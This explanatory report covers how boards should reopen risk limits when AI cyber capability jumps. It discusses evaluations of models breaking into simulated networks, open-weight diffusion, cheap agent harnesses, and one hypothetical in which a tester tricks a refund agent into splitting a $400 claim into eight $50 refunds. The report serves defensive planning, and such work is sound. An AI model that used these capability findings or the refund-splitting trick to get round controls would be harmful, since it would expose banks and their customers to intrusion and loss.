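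A bank that waits for its yearly review can meet the requirement for an annual review and still run much more risk than its board accepted. Suppose the board approves its statement in January, ten critical flaws appear each quarter, and at the start of April better AI raises the chance that each flaw is exploited from 0.1% to 0.5%. If nobody acts until the following January, the chance of at least one serious intrusion during the year is about 15%, three times what the board accepted. If the bank cuts its deadline to three and a half days within a month, the chance is about 6%.

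American regulators are moving to ask less of most banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for the Heightened Standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it criticized the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and argued that smaller banks should be free to design frameworks suited to their own business. It cited the duty to review and approve the risk appetite statement as an example of an overly administrative role for boards. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), the change would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. A national bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would fall outside the standards unless the OCC decided it was highly complex or posed a heightened risk. By early September 2026, the OCC (2026) had not included the change in its list of final rules for the year.

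The OCC has withdrawn its recovery planning guidelines, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). The guidelines included a section on triggers, but these were meant for a bank under severe financial stress, not for one whose limits had become outdated.

In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a shift away from concerns about process and documentation. A missing explanation for a 14-day deadline looks like a documentation problem until an intruder gets in, so examiners will probably be less inclined to raise it. An American board that wants a firm duty to reopen its limits will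 most likely have to write its own.

### Impact tolerances in the United Kingdom

British regulators took a different approach to operational disruption, such as a failed payment system. Under rules that the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2021, banks, insurers and some other financial firms must identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each. This is the maximum tolerable disruption, measured in time and, where useful, other terms. Firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

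A conventional risk appetite statement considers how likely an event is, while a firm setting an impact tolerance assumes the disruption has already happened and asks how much of it customers and markets could withstand. A bank might decide that customers can't go without payments for more than 24 hours. Like the retailer's limit on website outages, this caps an outcome directly, so it doesn't become outdated when attackers' abilities jump.

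A jump in AI capabilities can still make the test outdated. Which attacks are plausible depends on what attackers can do, and a bank that has practiced recovering one system may be unprepared for an attack on five at once. The bank would have the same 24-hour tolerance and a record of passing its tests, but the board would no longer learn much from the results.

Impact tolerances also leave gaps. A thief can copy customer records without interrupting any service, and a limit on how long one outage lasts does not restrict how often outages happen. So a bank still needs something like the 5% limit on intrusions.

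The British rules on review resemble the American ones. Firms must revisit their important services and tolerances at least once a year, and sooner after a material change to their business or market. A sudden improvement in criminals' tools does not clearly count as either kind of change, although a sensible firm would treat it as a reason to rerun its tests.

### Whether the frameworks reduce losses

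Supervisors have mostly studied whether banks adopted the recommended practices. For the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), they graded large financial firms in seven areas. Nearly half of the firms did not meet all the criteria for the risk management function or for the responsibilities of the risk committee. In emerging and developing economies, nearly 65% fell short on the risk management function.

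The firms had made more progress in defining the board's role and in giving chief risk officers independence and authority. Risk appetite frameworks needed further work from both firms and regulators. Very few firms could give clear examples of using their framework in a strategic decision, according to The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013). No country in the review specifically expected internal auditors to regularly assess risk management across the whole firm.

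In a 2013 paper on about 70 large American bank holding companies, finance professors Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. Its measures included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Banks with higher scores also had a lower risk of extreme losses over the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

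Walter Gontarek and Yacine Belghitar examined boards' risk appetite practices more directly in a 2018 study of American banks, and also reported favorable results.

It is hard to tell from such studies how much of the benefit comes from the framework. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful chief risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the benefit may come from their caution rather than from the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli's index also does not measure how good a bank's limits were or how quickly the bank revised them. Their results support giving somebody enough authority to object, which Lehman's chief risk officer lacked when her colleagues overruled her. They are much weaker evidence that a written appetite statement helps, and they do not test whether a faster review would have reduced losses.

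The studies also deal mainly with financial risks, which banks can measure fairly well. Their results may not apply to non-financial risks, which the Australian firms kept within appetite much less often.

### Risk appetite as a paper exercise

Some critics doubt that risk appetite belongs in regulation. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in his 2009 essay *The risk management of nothing* that an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. He thought risk management had become too concerned with producing an audit trail. He wanted regulators and boards to understand risk appetite as the result of a continuing process within the organization that involves values as much as measurements.

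Norman Marks, a former head of internal audit who writes about risk management, makes the more practical objection that people take risks whenever they make business decisions, and a statement approved by the board rarely helps them decide. He also doubts that a firm can usefully combine different kinds of risk into a single amount.

Marks is right about the single amount. Adding the hypothetical bank's tolerance for wrongful refunds to its tolerance for intrusions would not help its directors. The Senior Supervisors Group complained in 2009 that few boards were willing to express all their limits as one overall appetite, but the unwilling boards may have had good reason. Marks's other objection is weaker against a well-designed framework. The bank's $50 refund rule, for instance, does determine what its AI agent may do in a particular case.

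The best evidence that risk appetite frameworks are more than paperwork is that some firms shrank or left businesses because of them. The Senior Supervisors Group described one firm that had committed to understanding every risk it took, and so left a profitable business it did not understand well. That business later caused other firms significant losses. Another firm halved its subprime assets before the crisis because its framework called for shrinking non-core businesses.

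At a third firm, traders exceeded a value-at-risk limit at the height of the crisis, and the business asked the board for a higher one. The risk committee refused, and its chair then spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the exposure was back within the limit.

These accounts come from interviews with unnamed firms, which had good reason to tell supervisors about their successes. The earlier self-ratings show that firms could overrate their own practices. The third case is still fairly persuasive, because the committee turned down a specific request when granting it would have been easier. But in all three cases, the firm kept to a risk appetite it had already set. None describes a board that found a limit was out of date and tightened it before anyone breached it.

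## What counts as a discontinuous shift in AI capability

A rule that calls for revisiting a board's risk limits after a "material change" is hard to apply to AI because AI systems improve constantly. The board needs to distinguish ordinary progress from a discontinuous shift, which is a change in capability or its consequences much larger than the earlier trend implied for the same period. The definition includes consequences because a modest gain in capability sometimes changes the risk a great deal.

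### Years of earlier progress in one step

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

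AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 historical trends. It calls a jump moderate if it is worth at least ten years of progress, large if it is worth at least a hundred, and robust if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, even though AI Impacts had picked trends it suspected of containing one. Nuclear weapons produced a jump worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

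Whether a shift counts as discontinuous depends heavily on the metric and trend chosen. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that also fits the data.

A ten-year threshold is far too long for a board that reviews its limits annually. For such a board, it is already serious if an ability expected at the end of the year arrives seven months early, in May.

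Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into an index of cyber ability. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored ahead of the trend since early 2025. The best estimate of its lead is about seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was about three months ahead.

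Mythos Preview is an example of a jump in measured ability. A board may also be unprepared when steady progress makes a whole task feasible, or when an existing ability suddenly becomes cheaper or easier to obtain. Sometimes an apparent jump is an artifact of how testers measured ability.

### Steady progress on a long task

Suppose a task has 32 steps, every step must succeed, and a system has the same independent chance p of success at each one. Its chance of finishing the task is p³².

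| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising per-step success from 90% to 98% raises overall success from about 3% to about 52%, but a chart of per-step success shows only an eight-point rise. Longer tasks require more reliable steps. A system needs about 93% per-step success for an even chance of finishing a 10-step task, and 99.3% for a 100-step task.

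The hypothetical bank's 14-day patching deadline failed when attackers became five times as likely to exploit each critical flaw. If an attack takes 32 steps and intrusions rise in proportion to completed attacks, an increase in the success rate per step from 90% to 95% is enough to cause that failure.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. That is an improvement of a little over a third, but Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

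The formula fits these results only roughly. Under it, a system that finished three times in ten would succeed at about 96% of steps and complete 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview's average of 22 suggests that the harder steps came late, although with ten attempts the difference could be luck. Real agents can also retry a failed step, which the formula does not account for.

The network was small and weakly defended. It had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and the testers gave it network access at the start. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

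### Cheaper attempts and wider access

Most capability charts plot the best models, but what criminals can do also depends on which models they can get and how many attempts they can afford. An attack with a 3.4% chance of success has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A twentyfold fall in price therefore helps an attacker on a fixed budget about as much as the improvement in success rate from 90% to 98% per step. In practice, the gain from cheaper attempts would be smaller, since attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reasons and defenders may notice the first few.

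Access can widen just as quickly. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure important software. A developer cannot restrict an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download and run it. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the open models also cost a fraction as much to run.

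AISI warned that these figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps. But if the lag stays near seven months, an ability could spread from a few selected companies to anyone with suitable hardware between annual reviews. The chart of the best models would show nothing unusual when this happened.

New software around an old model can have a similar effect. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that weaker models then closed the gap with a cheap harness, the software that directs a model's work and connects it to tools. A board that waited for a new model before revisiting its risk tolerance would have missed this change.

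### Jumps that come from the measure

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real. That year, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, that smaller models lacked and that appeared suddenly once models passed a certain size or amount of computing power. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that accuracy jumps when a test gives credit only for an exact answer, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly and predictably.

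*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how smooth improvement can appear as a sudden jump on a test. Let a model's underlying score be z = a log s + b, where s is its scale, and let the test result be 1 if z is above a pass mark and 0 otherwise. As s grows, z rises smoothly, but the test result goes from 0 to 1 in one step.

Later work showed that better scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. The same threshold appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer.

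In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even on a continuous score, so chance can affect whether a particular model acquires an ability. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), treats the question as open.

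A board can set its limits before researchers settle whether sudden jumps in AI capability are real. The researchers' pass marks were partly a matter of choice, but a bank can't adjust what counts as a break-in, because an intruder either gets in or does not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related point, that the dispute also depends on what a score means for real mastery of a task. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, someone tracking the continuous score is more likely to see the change coming, but the bank's losses could still rise abruptly.

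Testers can also create or hide jumps through how much computing they let a model use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising this cap changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Higher caps raised success rates by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder, and newer models gained more. If a tester raises the cap between two reports, part of the apparent progress comes from the extra computing. Keeping the cap low makes the reports understate what the newest models can do.

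Spending also complicates evidence from outside the laboratory. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026, after Mythos Preview came out. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI was much more confident that Mythos Preview was better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

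### A faster trend

Progress can also speed up without a jump. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI studied its general index of AI capability, which combines many benchmarks. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it selected the 17 that had set a new record. It then compared a single straight line through those records with two connected lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

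In the best fit, the top score's growth rate changed on 8 April 2024. The score rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The acceleration is more certain than its date or size. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its data, the 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled sets of records, depending on the statistical test. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have been speeding up gradually.

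A bend like this need not contain a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, but it still matters to a board that reviews its limits once a year. After a year at the new rate, the best models are about ten months ahead of the old trend, though Epoch AI's range allows for anywhere from four to 25 months.

Estimates of cyber progress changed even faster. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A board relying on the first estimate would have expected the tasks to become 2.8 times as long in a year, while the second implies 5.9 times.

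Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because the longest task in that set takes an expert only 12 hours and the models had almost stopped failing. It also could not tell whether the results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts' rule is to keep the old trend after one surprise and adopt a faster one after two in a row. A board might reasonably adopt the faster trend sooner, since reviewing a limit too early usually does less harm than reviewing it too late.

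### From no runs to every run

Results changed much more sharply on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says that the network has stronger security than the 32-step network and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but both newer Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

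| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step network | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 32-step network | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The tests were still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defense was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small and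 had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

These conditions make it hard to predict how the Astra models would perform against a real bank. They do less to explain the gap between the generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

The gap was also less extreme on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any at the top level. On a separate set of full attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

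Those gains are large, but far short of a change from no ability to complete ability. Zero Energy's difficulty probably happened to fall between the abilities of the two generations. Both models might have failed on a harder network and succeeded on an easier one.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records, so a chart of success rates would show no change between them. But Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts.

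### Learning of a change at release

Even AISI, which designs these tests and sees some models before release, did not predict the result. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A bank has much less information, because it can't test an unreleased model and may not know that one exists.

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December. OpenAI had released the model about two weeks earlier. An organization that relied on AISI's reports would have learned of the change only after the model was on sale, though the version on sale had safeguards that the test version lacked.

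Developers sometimes give earlier warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. A board that took the warning seriously had time to ask which of its limits assumed that attackers could not do this, but it could not calculate how much its own risk would rise.

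Even a release date can be a poor signal of a jump in capability. Between AISI's first two reports, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled its successes on the 32-step network under the same name. AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". This matters to organizations that use AI as well as those exposed to it, since a supplier could improve a model without anything changing in the customer's records.

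The abilities of open-weight models are easier to anticipate because a closed model has usually shown them first. If open-weight models match GPT-6.2 Astra after the same lag of four to seven months, they will do so between about March and June 2027. A board that approves its limits each January would face this between reviews, but the evidence it needs to prepare is already public.

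## Which events should force a board to reopen its limits

Public evidence of a jump in AI capability is of little use to a board if nobody has to act on it. A trigger is an observable event or reading, defined in advance, that requires someone to act or to review a limit by a set time.

A limit restrains what the organization itself does. An early-warning indicator is a reading that people watch but have no duty to act on, and a calendar review takes place whether or not anything has happened. The hypothetical bank that allows 14 days to fix critical software flaws could have all three, as well as a list of events that force its board to reopen the limit.

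| Tool | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Limit | Staff install fixes within 14 days of release |
| Early-warning indicator | Each month the security team charts how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws |
| Trigger | If attackers anywhere exploit two critical flaws in one quarter within a week of the fix, the head of security must recalculate the deadline within ten working days |
| Calendar review | The board reviews all its limits each January |

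The indicator and the trigger use the same data. The trigger also specifies a value, a person and a deadline, so an auditor can later check whether that person did the work.

### Duties to review and automatic restrictions

European banks must write recovery plans that include indicators to show when a crisis is starting. Under the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021), when an indicator is breached, the bank must finish escalating the breach internally within one business day and notify its supervisor within one more. It may then decide to do nothing, but it must explain why. The EBA allows this because a breach sometimes doesn't reflect any real deterioration.

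American law is stricter about bank capital. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019) describes how restrictions on a bank become more severe as its capital falls into lower categories. An undercapitalized bank must also submit a plan to restore its capital, so the same event triggers both a restriction and a review.

A duty to review leaves the decision with people who may want to carry on as before. Credit Suisse's managers kept trading with Archegos despite about a year of limit breaches. An automatic restriction doesn't need managers' agreement, but it also takes effect when the measurement that triggers it is wrong. It therefore works best when the restriction is narrow and easy to reverse. For instance, a bank could suspend its AI agent's power to grant refunds while letting it keep answering questions.

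The two kinds work well together if the restriction stays in place until the review ends. Managers who want the agent back then have a reason to finish the review, which a deadline alone would encourage them to postpone. The bank also has to decide beforehand who may lift the restriction.

The bank has fewer restrictions available against other people's AI. It can't switch off an attacker's model, but it can temporarily require faster fixes on internet-facing systems, though this means overtime and a greater chance of installing a faulty update.

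### Working back from the assumptions

US Army planners had a similar problem at the end of the Cold War, when the conditions their plans assumed were disappearing. The research organization RAND developed a method for them, and *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes its five steps. Planners list the important assumptions behind a plan and work out which ones could fail within the period it covers. They define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. Then they choose shaping actions, to influence whether it fails, and hedging actions, to prepare in case it does.

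An assumption is important only if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and that its long-range weapons would work. Fighting alone would not have changed how it operated, so only the assumption about weapons was important. The bank's 14-day deadline depends on the assumption that attackers usually need more than two weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack, which makes that assumption a strong candidate. The assumption that attackers use AI is a weak candidate because little would change if it were false.

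People find it hard to list what they take for granted. Dewar and colleagues examined an Army plan and agreed with its writers that it rested on 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents had never stated. To find out what might upset those assumptions, the researchers asked a panel to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each member could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. A board could run the same exercise with a shorter sleep of, say, one year. If a director asks "Can criminals rent an agent that breaks into a mid-sized bank?", that capability is worth monitoring.

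Good signposts are hard to misread or fake. The Army researchers considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that no single UN intervention would prove that this had happened. The oil company Shell had a clearer sign. Its planners feared that the Soviet Union would open up and sell cheap gas to Europe, undercutting a costly platform in the North Atlantic. They named people who might lead such an opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

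Under this method, a precaution can wait if a warning will come early enough to carry it out, or if the organization can carry it out quickly once the assumption has failed. Otherwise the organization should consider acting now. The bank can suspend refunds in minutes, so that precaution can wait. Learning to install every critical fix within three and a half days might take half a year, and attackers may improve without warning, so the bank should start before any trigger fires.

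Water managers later added numerical thresholds. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) distinguish a signpost, the information to track, from a trigger, the value at which a planned response begins. They also estimate each measure's "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting its objective. For fresh water in the Rhine delta, they judged that the current Dutch policy would last about 30 years. Later model results suggested about 50 years if the country accepted a shortage once in ten years. The sell-by date therefore depends on what people will tolerate as well as on the climate.

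Flood planners on the Thames use the same logic. The Thames Barrier closes to keep high tides out of London, and it has to close more often as the sea rises. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, give 70 closures a year as the threshold beyond which the barrier would become less reliable. Engineers would have to raise the river walls upstream before closures reached that number, so that the barrier could stay open more often. The planners find the latest date for that decision by projecting when closures will reach 70 a year and subtracting the years needed to design and build the walls. They use the earliest date in the projected range because the projection is uncertain.

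The plan has since been fully revised. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050. The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, but the time allowed for planning the work rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15, which moved the latest start date from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030. An organization's estimate of how long it needs to respond can also become outdated.

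*Taking an adaptive approach* describes a schedule for the Thames as well, with the Environment Agency checking its indicators every five years and updating the plan every ten. That is far too slow for AI, but the same considerations apply to choosing indicators. Haasnoot and colleagues note that sea level and land use change gradually and are fairly easy to track, while natural variation can obscure a trend in peak river flows for years. Serious intrusions at any one bank are also hard to track, because they are too rare to show a trend. The length of task that an AI system can complete is easier to track, as sea level is.

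A board can borrow the arithmetic with some confidence, but none of this proves that the methods lead to better decisions. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method's worth, and the Rhine study was an illustration that relied partly on expert judgment.

### How early a trigger has to fire

Suppose a limit is safe only while some measure of AI capability stays below a certain level, the measure doubles every d months, and the organization needs L months to put new controls in place. The measure will grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) during those L months, so the organization has to start work on the controls by the time the measure reaches 2^(−L/d) of that level.

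If d is 4 and L is 6, that is 2^(−1.5), or about 35%. Capability also arrives in releases, and one release might double the measure overnight, taking a reading from just under the trigger to nearly twice the trigger before anyone had started work. To allow for this, the board has to halve the figure to about 18%.

These values of d and L are illustrative. The table shows how much the results depend on them. The figures in brackets allow for one doubling release.

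| | Controls take 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure doubles every 4 months | 84% (42%) | 59% (30%) | 35% (18%) | 13% (6%) |
| Measure doubles every 8 months | 92% (46%) | 77% (39%) | 59% (30%) | 35% (18%) |

Suppose the bank's patching deadline is safe as long as attackers' models cannot reliably finish work that would take a human expert 100 hours. With d at 4 and L at 6, the trigger should be 35 hours, or 18 hours with the allowance for a sudden release. The UK AI Security Institute's timed cyber tasks went up to only 12 hours, so a bank that relied on them could not have detected when models reached either trigger.

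If a board overestimates the doubling time, d, its new controls can arrive too late. The institute's estimate of d for those tasks fell from eight months to 4.7. A board that used the older estimate and needed six months to put new controls in place would have set its trigger at 59% of the danger level. At the faster rate, the measure rises from there to the danger level in about three and a half months, two and a half months before the controls are ready.

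L includes the time it takes to find out and decide, as well as the time to do the work. If a six-month job has to wait three months for the next quarterly board meeting, L becomes nine months and the trigger drops from 35% to 21%. If the trigger were 6%, the lowest figure in the table, it would be hard to persuade directors that anything was wrong when it was reached. An organization with a trigger that low will usually do better to shorten L, by agreeing contracts, budgets and authority in advance, than to rely on a trigger that looks absurdly early.

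Automatic restrictions also help here. If the bank can impose one within a week, the trigger for it can sit at about 96% of the danger level, and an overshoot leaves the bank exposed only for days. So a board can set an early trigger for the slow work and a late one for the quick restriction. The late trigger should then cause far fewer false alarms.

### Nine candidate events

The calculation works only for things whose rise can be measured. Many events that should prompt a board to reopen a limit happen without a measurable rise beforehand, and they differ in who notices them and how soon.

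| Event | Who can see it first | How early | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written assumption fails | Whoever maintains the assumption | Before losses, if someone tracks it | Review |
| An outside test shows new capability | Testers and developers, then everyone | Weeks or months before criminals have it, or after they do | Review |
| The organization's own system gains permissions | The organization | Before the change | Hold the change until a review |
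| A supplier changes a model without notice | The supplier | Only afterwards, through testing | Restrict, then review |
| A near miss | Front-line staff | After the failure, before the loss | Review |
| A safeguard proves not to work | Testers, the supplier or an attacker | Before the loss, if testers are first | Restrict, then review |
| A test stops telling systems apart | Anyone who reads the scores | While the trend is still visible | Replace the test |
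| A supplier withdraws access | The organization | At once, or with notice | Switch to the fallback, then review |
| A supervisor issues a notice | The supervisor, then the recipient | Often late | Review |

A failed assumption is the general case, since the other eight events matter mainly as signs that some belief behind a limit is wrong. The wording of an assumption affects how easily managers can deny that it has failed. The bank assumed that each of 40 flaws a year carried a 0.1% chance of intrusion, or about one intrusion in 25 years, and it could never disprove that figure from its own records. The bank also needs an assumption that people can check, such as how soon attackers exploit new flaws elsewhere. A false alarm then takes a few days of an analyst's time.

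Capability results from outside the organization are easy to dismiss. The UK institute's tests were easier than a real attack, so a reluctant manager can truthfully say they weren't realistic. The board should settle that argument in advance by naming the tests it will accept and the result that would reopen its limits. False alarms could be frequent, since developers release new models every few weeks, though each would take little effort to handle. Frontier developers also set triggers for re-testing their own models.

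The organization controls changes to its own systems' permissions, so this event gives it more warning than any other on the list. People usually get around such a trigger by making the change in small steps. A bank that would review a rise in the refund cap from $50 to $100 might approve $60, then $75, then $100 without a review. The bank can prevent this by comparing each request with the permissions at the last full review instead of last month's. If the review proves unnecessary, the bank has only delayed a useful feature.

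A supplier's unannounced updates are much harder to detect, because a model can improve under the same name, as Claude Mythos Preview did. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, found little evidence that firms' contracts covered model updates, and few firms monitored their AI systems continuously.

The bank could test the agent itself. Suppose that each day it sends the agent 500 new refund requests whose correct answers it already knows, and sets the trigger at 20 or more mistakes in a day. If the agent normally gets 1 in 50 wrong, the bank can expect ten mistakes a day, and chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a year. If an update raises the error rate to 1 in 10, the bank can expect 50 mistakes a day and will almost certainly notice on the first day. The trigger is also hard to dispute, because nobody has to prove what the supplier changed.

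Near misses are the easiest events to explain away because nothing was lost. If a clerk happens to spot a fraudulent refund before the money leaves, managers can call it a success for the bank's controls. But the limit is weaker than it looked if the loss was prevented by luck or by a check that nobody had counted on when setting the limit. The bank shouldn't convene a full review for every near miss, since staff who fear the paperwork will stop reporting them.

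The case for an automatic restriction is strong when a safeguard proves not to work, because the limit was set on the assumption that it did. For example, a tester might persuade the agent to pay a $400 claim as eight refunds of $50. Each refund is within the cap, but the cap no longer limits how much the agent pays on a claim. The supplier may reply that the trick is unrealistic or that it has already fixed the problem. In either case, the bank can keep the restriction until the tester tries again and fails. A mistaken finding would mean only a few days of manual approvals.

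Once a test can no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, its scores won't reveal further gains, and managers may present flat results, such as the two Astra models' perfect records, as stability. Until the bank finds a harder test, it should assume that capability is still growing at the last measured rate. If that is too pessimistic, the bank will have paid for a new test and perhaps tightened a limit early.

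Losing a supplier can add risk, because the bank set its staffing and outage tolerances on the assumption that the agent would handle most customers, and it may also use AI to find its own flaws. APRA found that few firms had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. The trigger should name a duration, because managers can always say that access will be back soon, but the duration should be long enough that routine outages don't set it off.

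Notices from supervisors tend to arrive late. American examiners issued their formal finding on Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk only four months before the bank failed. But a supervisor may know of threats that the public doesn't, and a notice addressed to one firm is almost impossible to ignore. General guidance, including APRA's call for boards to have clearly defined triggers, is easier to ignore. If a notice turns out to be a false alarm, the firm loses little beyond the time spent on a review it could probably use anyway.

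### What a false alarm is worth

A trigger should fire more readily when a missed event would cost far more than a false alarm, as with the patching deadline. In a hypothetical case, a review costs $20,000 and a serious intrusion $10 million, attackers have become five times as likely to exploit each flaw, and the January review is three months away. Reviewing now brings new controls into force three months sooner, however long they take to implement. If ten critical flaws appear in that time, the chance of an intrusion falls from 4.9% to 1.0%, which reduces the expected loss by about $390,000. Excluding the cost of faster patching, the review pays for itself even if only about one alarm in twenty is real.

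The refund restriction needs a higher share of real alarms to be worthwhile. Suppose checking a refund takes $2 of a person's time and catches every mistake. For a $50 refund, checking saves $1 on average if the alarm is false and 1 refund in 50 is wrong, and $5 if the alarm is real and 1 in 10 is wrong. The restriction therefore breaks even when a quarter of the alarms are real, and that share would be higher if we counted customers' dislike of waiting.

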